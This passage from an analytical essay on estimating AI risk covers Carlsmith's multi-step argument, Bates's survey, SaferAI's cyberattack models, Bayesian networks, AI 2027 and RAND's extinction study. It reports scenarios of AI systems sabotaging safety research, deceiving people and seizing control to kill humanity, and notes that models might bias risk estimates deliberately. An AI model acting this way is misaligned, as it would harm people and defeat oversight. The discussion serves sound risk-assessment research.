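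The Trump example also doesn't prove that dividing a question into steps usually fails. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a low initial estimate might not have been unreasonable. Readers of his essay complained that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an analysis without finding a mistake in it. One reader who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

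### Estimates by the same people with fewer steps

A better test compares estimates that the same people made with fewer steps and with more. The largest such comparison is in Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. They also directly estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI system would cause a catastrophe. Unlike Carlsmith's figures, all of these answers assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and none had a deadline.

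| Who | Estimate with fewer steps | Product of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% (three premises) | 5% |
| Soares | 77% (three premises) | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% (overall figure) | 44% |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 23% (direct estimate) | 19% |
| Bates's 14 experts | 39% (direct estimate) | 30% |

The six-step figure is lower in four of the five rows, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and the same in Carlsmith's own. The reductions range from about a tenth to a third, much less than the gap between 27 and 4.7 percent in the worked example.

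This comparison may understate the effect. People who answer both ways can adjust one answer to fit the other, and Carlsmith admitted that his shorter versions were a weak check because he had grown used to thinking in six premises. Part of Kokotajlo's gap may come from scenarios outside the six premises. Even so, the evidence suggests that a chain of steps lowers people's estimates only moderately when they already have an overall figure in mind. It could lower them more for people who have not yet formed a view.

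### Low-risk and high-risk worlds in Bates's simulation

Bates was mainly interested in the spread of the answers. He took his method from a study by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord of why humanity has found no alien civilisations. They pointed out that even if the average number of civilisations is high, there can still be a good chance that there are none. Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Each result was the level of risk in one possible "world".

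In about half of these worlds the risk of catastrophe was below 3 percent, while in about 5 percent of them it was 50 percent or higher. Low risks are more common because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. For example, four steps at 60 percent, one at 10 percent and one at 100 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent. Bates concluded that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, but that if it does not, the danger is much greater than the average. Bates therefore recommended more research into which kind of world this is, and separate plans for each.

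The essay's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6 percent, while multiplying the typical answer to each question gave 18.7 percent. A reader commented on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, that random sampling could not have caused this drop. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates recalculated with ordinary averages and got 9.7 percent.

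The 1.6 percent figure is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down sharply. In the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, one at 53 percent and one at 0.07 percent, this mean is 2.8 percent, although the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent. The 1.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. Bates defended the choice only mildly and, more importantly, maintained that any single figure would mislead.

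The spread also has problems because the method is, as Bates conceded, "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It draws each answer from a different person, which separates the answers of people who are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Low answers did cluster somewhat, with two respondents each giving three probabilities below 10 percent and another giving four. Keeping each person's answers together would probably have produced more worlds at both extremes, though Bates did not think the correlation was strong enough to overturn the main result.

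Another commenter questioned what the worlds represent. One respondent might think survival depends on a coin toss. Another might be unsure whether the problem is very easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 percent chance. Both would answer 50 percent, and the simulation would treat them identically. Bates's distribution therefore shows how much people disagree but leaves out most of each person's own uncertainty. A survey would have to ask each respondent for a distribution to recover the tails.

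### Routes outside the six premises

Carlsmith described his estimate as a lower bound, because an AI takeover could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident. He added "a percentage point or two" for such cases, making the total 6 or 7 percent. In the later forum discussion, he said only that he did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk, which would allow a total of about 10 percent. His addition may be too small, as the students' estimates for the residual category were in the fault-tree experiments, but nobody knows the right figure here.

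Other routes do not involve power-seeking, and Carlsmith deliberately left them out. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that forecasts built like his can miss important dangers. Its examples include a terrorist who uses an AI model's scientific knowledge to carry out a catastrophic attack, and companies whose automated production gradually uses up the land, water and air that people need.

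Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops one such route in detail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and falling wages. Bales also claims that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the combined damage could amount to an existential catastrophe.

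Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agents have limitless ambitions. Many takeover scenarios would not work under these assumptions, so a polycrisis would mostly happen in futures that Carlsmith counts as safe from power-seeking AI. It would add to the total risk from AI but not to Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate.

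Bales argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to study and gives no probability, so how much it would add is unknown. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the assumptions have a 50 percent chance of holding and a polycrisis then has a 2 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the scenario would add one percentage point. Bales also sets aside ways AI might reduce the harms, such as by improving defence against cyberattacks, but acknowledges that a full assessment would have to consider them.

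A shared cause affects separate routes to catastrophe and steps in a chain in opposite ways. If two routes each have a 10 percent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. If the same failure of government would cause both, so that they always occur together, the chance is only 10 percent. Adding up the probabilities from separate threat models can therefore overstate the total risk.

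Small errors also accumulate across a long list of routes to catastrophe, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes as the reverse of Yudkowsky's problem. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 1 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent. If an analyst who is reluctant to give very low probabilities puts each route at 5 percent, the estimated chance rises to about 40 percent.

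## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published results from nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Carlsmith estimated the probability of one catastrophe, but a model of cyberattacks can produce a whole distribution of losses, which makes it easier to see what happens to the tails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses the method described earlier, in which experts estimate each part of a risk and a computer combines their ranges.

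### From benchmark scores to annual damage

Each model covers one type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state agencies that spy on governments. The expected damage in a year is the product of four factors:

$$\text{damage per year}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

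As an invented example, 100 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. The probability of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack, and experts estimate each one assuming the previous step succeeded.

SaferAI first estimated every factor for a world without AI, mostly from records of past attacks. It then tied the factors to two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that measure what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Experts imagined an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimated each factor for attackers with unrestricted access to it. For every estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth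 lay between those limits. They then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters and estimated again.

To combine the answers, SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, whereas Bates's simulation mixed answers from different people and so lost much of the difference between consistent optimists and consistent pessimists.

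The method takes a lot of money and expert time. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide as many as 50 sets of estimates in each round. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. According to SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one model cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

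For the other eight models, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using simulated experts more generally, because they are cheap enough to use widely and fast enough to keep up with changing threats, and because other people can reproduce and audit their estimates.

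### The tails of human and simulated estimates

The human and the simulated experts both estimated the values in the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, so their answers can be compared directly. They largely agreed about probabilities, with the language model's figures within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, where the language model's figures were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

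The human and simulated experts' distributions also had different shapes. To compare shape alone, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the width of its middle half. The tails of the human distribution grew heavier as the assumed AI ability rose. The simulated experts' distribution had no such trend, and its values stayed closer to the median.

In almost all of the nine models, the absolute spread of losses grew with AI ability. However, a distribution can become wider without becoming heavier-tailed. If every possible loss doubles, the range doubles too, but the worst loss is still the same multiple of the median.

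The tails of the human experts' estimates probably grew for two reasons. The experts had evidence about the AI systems of the time but had to guess about stronger ones. They also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder, and disagreement widens the pooled distribution. If one expert in nine expects ten times as much damage as the others, that expert's answers form a tail in the pooled distribution, even if every individual range is narrow.

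Five characters played by one language model have less room to disagree, and Murray and colleagues suspect that theirs were too similar. According to their method paper, they asked the model to check its estimates against real-world expectations, which may also have discouraged extreme answers.

Nobody yet knows which distribution is more accurate, because SaferAI has not tested the models against real incidents. The human answers had obvious flaws. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

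Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people should if they treat disagreement as a sign that they may be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, the human experts' heavier tails are probably the safer guide, but this conclusion is based on nine people and one type of attack.

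The comparison cannot show whether decomposition itself shrinks the tails, because both groups answered the same detailed questions. It does suggest that decomposition could shrink them indirectly. Human experts are too expensive for the thousands of estimates a detailed method needs, and the cheaper substitute produced thinner tails.

### How narrower ranges can lower the mean

In two of the nine models, those of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large firms, expected damage was lower with the AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues think two effects combined to cause this. The simulated experts often argued that AI tools of that time would hinder skilled attackers by creating extra work or misleading them. The ranges they gave were also often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the mean even if the best guess does not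 change.

A lognormal distribution shows how large the second effect can be. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so a few losses are far larger than the rest. If the median is $m$ and $\sigma$ measures the spread, then

$$\text{95th percentile}=m\,e^{1.645\sigma},\qquad \text{mean}=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

| Example | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Share of the mean from the worst 5% of outcomes |
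|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | $1 million | $100 million | $50 million | 88% |
| Narrow range | $1 million | $20 million | $5.3 million | 57% |
| Narrow range, doubled median | $2 million | $40 million | $10.5 million | 57% |

Moving the 95th percentile from $100 million to $20 million cuts the mean by about nine tenths, although the median stays at $1 million. In the last row, AI has doubled the typical loss, but the mean is only about a fifth of the mean with the wide range. An analyst who compared that row with the top one would conclude that AI had made the attack much less costly.

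SaferAI's own curves are less sensitive than this because they have a fixed minimum $a$ and maximum $b$. For quantities, the mean of each curve is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $m$ is now the most likely value. With a minimum near zero and a most likely value of $1 million, lowering the maximum from $100 million to $20 million cuts the mean from about $17 million to $4 million. Murray and colleagues chose bounded curves partly because they exclude impossible values. The curves also exclude any loss per attack above the fitted maximum, however possible it may be.

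Small reductions also compound across the four factors, all of which fell in the espionage model. For example, if each factor fell by 10 percent, the total would fall by 34 percent.

These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI made the attacks less harmful. The argument about hindrance may be right, and it describes a benign outcome that threat models often leave out. But Murray and colleagues do not separate the effect of hindrance from the effect of the narrower ranges, so it is unclear whether expected damage would have fallen had the ranges stayed as wide as in the baseline.

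The way SaferAI presents its results can also hide the tail. Its main charts show the mean and the middle 50 percent of the distribution, and for the human experts the mean lay above that range. In the wide lognormal example, the middle 50 percent runs from about $150,000 to $6.6 million, while the mean is $50 million. The online summary mostly gives medians. This summary loss is mild because the full report also shows the whole distributions.

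### Attacks and outcomes outside the models

According to the method paper, SaferAI's categories of attackers, targets and methods can combine in 560 ways, of which the team modelled nine. It favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those in which it expected AI to make little difference. The selection therefore leaves out many unprecedented attacks, but also many that AI would barely affect.

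Murray and colleagues justify favoring familiar attacks by arguing that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for the number of attacks, but less so for the damage they do. In the earlier example of a technology with one disastrous year in 100, that year accounted for most of the mean loss.

Attacks that only AI makes possible are hard to fit into the method. Nobody carries them out without AI, so the baseline that the method would multiply is zero. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has imagined would need a different approach.

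Each model also follows a single path through an attack. For example, criminals who steal passwords may sell them to buyers who use them in several ways, but SaferAI counted only the harm from ransomware. Where a step does have alternative methods, the chance that at least one works is

$$P=1-(1-\ell)\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the chance that method $j$ works and $\ell$, which modellers call the leak term, is the chance of success by some method that is not in the model. The leak term does the same job as Kaplan and Garrick's row for all other scenarios. With two listed methods that each work 10 percent of the time, the total is 19 percent if $\ell$ is zero and 23 percent if $\ell$ is 5 percent. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that it had not included every path.

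The team often narrowed a scenario further to make its estimates more accurate. A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know how the system would affect cyber risk as a whole, and Murray and colleagues say estimating that would take many more models.

Expert review is unlikely to fill these gaps. In one test, SaferAI secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch errors in the listed probabilities, but experts can still overlook what a model omits. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment knew their subject and still allowed too little for missing branches. Murray and colleagues also note that reviewers who receive a finished model may keep their own estimates close to its estimates.

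Murray and colleagues would model fat tails separately, and these tails are most likely to be in the damage from each attack. They also suggest that decision-makers may find the probability that losses exceed a given amount more useful than the expected loss. Their scale measures harm only in money, although attacks on infrastructure could also kill people.

Other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. In the models, defenders do not respond as AI improves, and attackers can use AI systems without restriction. Murray and colleagues note that fully effective safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given AI system. The models therefore leave out some of the best outcomes as well as some of the worst, and it is unclear which omission matters more.

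### Narrow questions or one overall estimate

SaferAI argues for this much detail mainly because it shows exactly where experts disagree. Two people who give different figures for total damage may not know why they differ, but a detailed model lets them trace the difference to a particular factor. The detail also shows how AI adds to the risk. No single factor of the four explained the increase in every model, so a defender who watched only for more frequent attacks would miss cases where attacks succeed more often or do more damage.

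Detailed modeling can also reveal neglected dangers. SaferAI argues in its summary that the Reactor Safety Study did this for nuclear power by finding that seemingly minor events contributed more to accident risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The Three Mile Island accident, four years after the study, began with seemingly minor events.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader, Fabien, argued that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly for the annual damage, because they could then allow for effects that the formula leaves out. For instance, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead firms to improve their defences. Fabien also mentioned new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible, drastic government action if losses grew very large, and defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software.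 Some of these effects would make the worst outcomes worse and others would make good outcomes more likely, so a formula without them could miss both tails of the distribution.

Jakub Kryś, one of the report's authors, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. He cited a textbook on expert judgement that points to three older studies in which detailed questions produced better estimates. He also worried that experts who give one overall figure may each have a different scenario in mind. But he acknowledged that combining the narrow answers might cancel any gain in accuracy.

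Fabien was unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. He argued that if they agree about every part but not about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and SaferAI's choice of formula hides that disagreement. Kryś suggested that differences in the total might come only from different readings of the question. He conceded that these differences could be useful, since averaging over many readings might cover more of the uncertainty, and said he had no good counterargument.

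He hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the overall ones to check the detailed models, but SaferAI has lacked the money and experts' time. Until someone collects both, we can't tell from the cyber results whether decomposition raised or lowered the estimated risk. Bates's comparison of direct and six-step estimates is still the closest evidence, though it concerned a different danger.

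### Correlated factors and multiple models

Kryś also said that treating the models' factors as independent is a limiting assumption. Experts do estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they estimate all the factors for the same level of AI ability, which accounts for some of the dependence between them. But the simulation leaves out other links, such as the likelihood that more attackers will try a method that often works. As with Carlsmith's six steps, leaving out shared causes makes both extremes look less likely.

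The workshop on AI risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues organised made clear why this is hard to fix. A model with $k$ factors has

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might be correlated. Five factors make ten pairs, and ten factors, as in the ransomware model, make 45. Somebody would have to estimate each correlation with very little data, and errors in those estimates could do more harm than the assumption of independence. This is an argument for models with fewer parts. Many participants doubted that extra detail was worth having when the evidence was so thin, because the results then depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

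The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models of the same risk. Weather forecasters already combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts can be more confident where AI risk models agree, and should examine the assumptions behind any disagreement. Combining models could help with narrowing if analysts combine the full distributions and not only the central estimates. It would do little to correct omission if every model left out the same scenario.

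How much it matters that a model leaves out extreme outcomes depends on what the model is used for. An estimate that is too low may still be good enough for choosing the most helpful of three safeguards. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release, because that decision depends on how bad the outcome could be. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest using cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates to set safety thresholds.

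Some participants distrusted simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in testing them, since few people understand both AI and the relevant dangers. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because language models would be estimating the risks of systems much like themselves. More capable models might give biased answers, perhaps deliberately. Superforecasters could also substitute for experts, but it is unclear how well they would handle such technical questions.

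### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

The workshop paper compares SaferAI's method with a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley. That proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which uncertain quantities influence which others. Each quantity has a set of possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

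Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system can work for long periods without human help. If it can, a severe attack has a 20 percent chance of happening, and if it cannot, a 1 percent chance. The overall chance is

$$0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.01=0.029$$

or 2.9 percent. If tests then raise the chance that the system can work alone to 50 percent, the chance of a severe attack rises to 10.5 percent. The network also works backwards. If a severe attack happened before anyone ran the tests, the chance that the system could work alone would rise from 10 to about 69 percent.

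SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to combine its estimates. The main difference is that each of its networks follows one attack from start to finish, whereas the Berkeley researchers want a network that several threat scenarios can share. Their network would also cover everything that determines whether AI has made cyber risk intolerable, including defences. Linking AI ability to many steps would represent their common cause directly, and modelling defences could bring back some of the benign outcomes that SaferAI excludes by holding defences fixed.

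The Berkeley researchers also think their approach suits rare disasters. Statistical methods that look for trends need many past cases, whereas a Bayesian network needs only the conditions that would lead to the event and a probability for each. Engineers have used such networks to study ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. But for an unprecedented AI disaster, most of the probabilities would come from expert judgement, so the network would repeat any ranges the experts set too narrowly and omit any causes they missed. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may be too little data for a complex network to give meaningful results. They propose checking whether each network leaves out important variables.

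Another problem is that the number of probabilities can grow exponentially. A quantity that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use them to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, which was one of Fabien's objections to SaferAI's models.

The Berkeley researchers worry about both too much and too little attention to extremes. They found that the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks concentrate on new and dramatic abilities, such as breaking into a fully protected corporate network without human help. Such attacks would do great damage but are currently unlikely, and focusing on them could lead companies to overlook how AI gradually improves ordinary attacks. SaferAI, by contrast, tended to choose scenarios based on attacks that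 are already common. Detailed threat models can therefore draw attention towards extremes or away from them, depending on which scenarios analysts choose.

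## AI 2027 and RAND's study of human extinction

SaferAI counted harm in money and favoured familiar attacks, so its models left out human extinction. Two other detailed works, both published in the spring of 2025, dealt with it directly. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025). In the ending they thought more likely, AI systems kill almost everyone. A month later the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long studied nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, even for an advanced AI system.

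### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Lifland began drafting the scenario in early 2024. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, then founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to produce it. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

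In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems that write code speed up AI research and help build their own successors. Within about a year, they go from automating programming to outperforming the best humans at every mental task. China steals the leading American company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. The company then finds signs that its AI systems are sabotaging its safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

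In the race ending, the company carries on, governments and businesses hand the systems more and more control, and in 2030 the systems kill nearly all humans. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

The team wrote the race ending first and says it was not aiming for any particular outcome. It added the hopeful slowdown ending later, starting from roughly the same premises. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland recalled trying to write a good ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but the team could not find one that seemed realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, the institute where Soares works, goes further and dismisses the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

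This difficulty is only weak evidence that good outcomes are unlikely. As Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways makes a poor story, even if its total probability is high. Both endings assume that superintelligence arrives within a year or so of automated programming, so neither covers a future in which progress stalls. The hopeful ending is not especially benign either. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that power would by default go to fewer than a hundred technology magnates and officials.

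In July 2026 the team published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he offers the scenario as a proposal, not a prediction, so it does not show how likely a good outcome is.

### The probability of the story

AI 2027's authors never gave the whole story a single probability. Lifland told AXRP they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They tried to choose the most likely answer to the largest questions, but filled in many details they knew were improbable. For instance, he recalled giving the AI systems' exact goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

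The year in the title was the authors' most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI arriving is 5 percent in 2026, 15 in 2027, 12 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 8 in 2030, with a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is still a 50 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

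Many readers missed this distinction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer medians, which exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed.

Lifland also described a way in which a detailed story can be too tame. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. In any given month, the most likely thing is that it does not happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest development will produce three uneventful years. But the chance of at least one such event in 36 months is

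$$1-0.97^{36}\approx0.67$$

or 67 percent. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more surprises, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched. The same habit would also leave out strokes of good luck, such as an unexpected breakthrough in safety research.

### The dispute over the forecasting model

The team supported its dates with a model based partly on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR had found that time horizons were doubling at a fairly steady rate. Lifland's original model gave a 45 percent chance that this steady growth would continue, 45 percent that it would accelerate and 10 percent that it would slow down.

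Acceleration makes an enormous difference. If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later doubling takes a fraction $r$ of the time before it, then infinitely many doublings take only

$$T+Tr+Tr^2+\dots=\frac{T}{1-r}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling is 5 percent shorter than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten years. If each is 10 percent shorter, it takes five years, and if each is 15 percent shorter, three years and four months. Lifland defends using a curve that reaches infinity because he thinks AI should eventually beat humans at tasks of any length. But he accepts that it is very hard to decide how much shorter each doubling should be, and he chose the figure partly by intuition.

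The blogger titotal published the most detailed criticism, arguing that the accelerating curve had almost no supporting evidence and that choosing it was arbitrary. titotal also found that a graph the team had publicised did not show the model's typical results. Another reader thought the model had so many adjustable numbers that the team might as well have drawn its graph by hand.

Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted the mistake in the graph and paid titotal $500 for finding it and other errors. They agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but replied that no model could rely on data alone and still include every important factor. They also maintained that their conclusion still held, since an updated version of the model gave about a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman programming by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance would exceed 10 percent even without the built-in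 acceleration.

Titotal's objections count more against the forecast's precision than against the possibility it describes. If nobody knows how strongly progress will accelerate, the range of dates should extend both earlier and later.

### How the authors scored and revised their forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI scored 85 percent on a software-repair benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

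By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. They counted its section on China as a miss because they had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects.

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had produced their own versions of the timelines model, at first found the AI 2027 scenario far-fetched. A year later, it judged many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Informed people can therefore underrate an unusual future even when they have read a detailed account of it.

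However, these scores provide little evidence about extinction. The two endings share the same events until the committee votes in 2027, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 could be evidence for one over the other. The authors also use the scores mainly to adjust the scenario's speed. If events look roughly on track but slow, they lengthen the timetable and keep the storyline.

Their published medians for AGI show how much their views moved.

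| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's median fell by seven years while he worked on the scenario and then rose by four. Several things changed at once, so the fall doesn't show that detail made a dramatic future seem nearer. He attributes it to early results from the model and better benchmark scores than he expected, and he thinks spending time with people who expected AGI soon also had some effect. According to FutureSearch, both men moved their forecasts earlier again at the start of 2026.

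The August update shows two ways of allowing for what a model omits. Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes, as he had done with the original model. Halstead thought the new model's 70 percent probability of automated programming by January 2030 was too high, and lowered it to 60 percent. But the team chose to forecast how fast AI could progress if only technical limits held it back. Its published dates therefore leave out futures in which governments deliberately slow AI down, which may include some of the best outcomes.

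### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the RAND study, explained its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). His team of three doubted that AI could cause extinction and set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

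It also set a strict standard, under which a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would not count as extinction because more than 800,000 would survive. The team worked out what each of three familiar dangers would require to cause extinction and compared those requirements with the obstacles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdicts.

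| Route | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but cannot rule it out |
| Deliberate overheating of the climate | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help to cause it |

The team found that, on all three routes, an AI system would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human help. Vermeer concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but he thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

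The study gives no probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers. It is closer to a test of whether the probability is zero. The team could rule out only one of its three routes, which is less reassuring than the phrase "very hard" suggests. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, noticed a similar gap between the full report and Vermeer's short article. For example, the report treats two of the ways AI could cause nuclear war as serious risks, and rejects them as routes to extinction only because some people would survive.

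### Routes and combinations that RAND did not examine

Suppose each of RAND's three routes has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in extinction. Together they contribute at most 0.3 percentage points to the total risk. If all the other routes together have a 2 percent chance, they account for most of the risk, and studying RAND's three further would hardly change the estimate of total risk.

The Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI system would keep to these three methods. RAND chose them because people commonly see them as threats to human existence, but a more capable mind might find others. Still, RAND's point that humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet applies to any direct attack, which would have to reach the last isolated communities. The finding is therefore some evidence that other direct attacks would also be hard, but much weaker evidence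 about futures in which people lose power first.

The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The effect of a combination depends heavily on whether the same people would survive each disaster. For example, two disasters might each leave 1 percent of eight billion people alive if they happened alone. About 800,000 people would live through both if surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, but up to 80 million would if the same remote communities were safe from both. Analysts can't tell which figure is closer by studying each disaster separately.

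### Starting from a trend or from an end state

*AI 2027* works forward from trends. By the time its AI systems turn on humanity, they have most of the requirements on RAND's list. Companies and governments have given them factories, robots and authority because the systems are useful and rivals are doing the same. The systems wait until they can survive without people, and Lifland describes what follows as "overdetermined".

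RAND starts from extinction and works backwards, so it treats the same abilities as barriers that a hostile system would have to overcome. It does not assess how likely people are to remove those barriers themselves for ordinary commercial and military reasons. *AI 2027* presents each step as the natural continuation of the one before, so readers can easily overlook points where the trend could break. These different starting points, along with the effect of vivid stories on judgement, probably explain much of the difference in how remote extinction seems in the two works.

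How a study defines the end state also matters. The Observatory points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. One commenter replied that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but permanent loss of control is also an extreme catastrophe, and Carlsmith counted it as one in his estimate.

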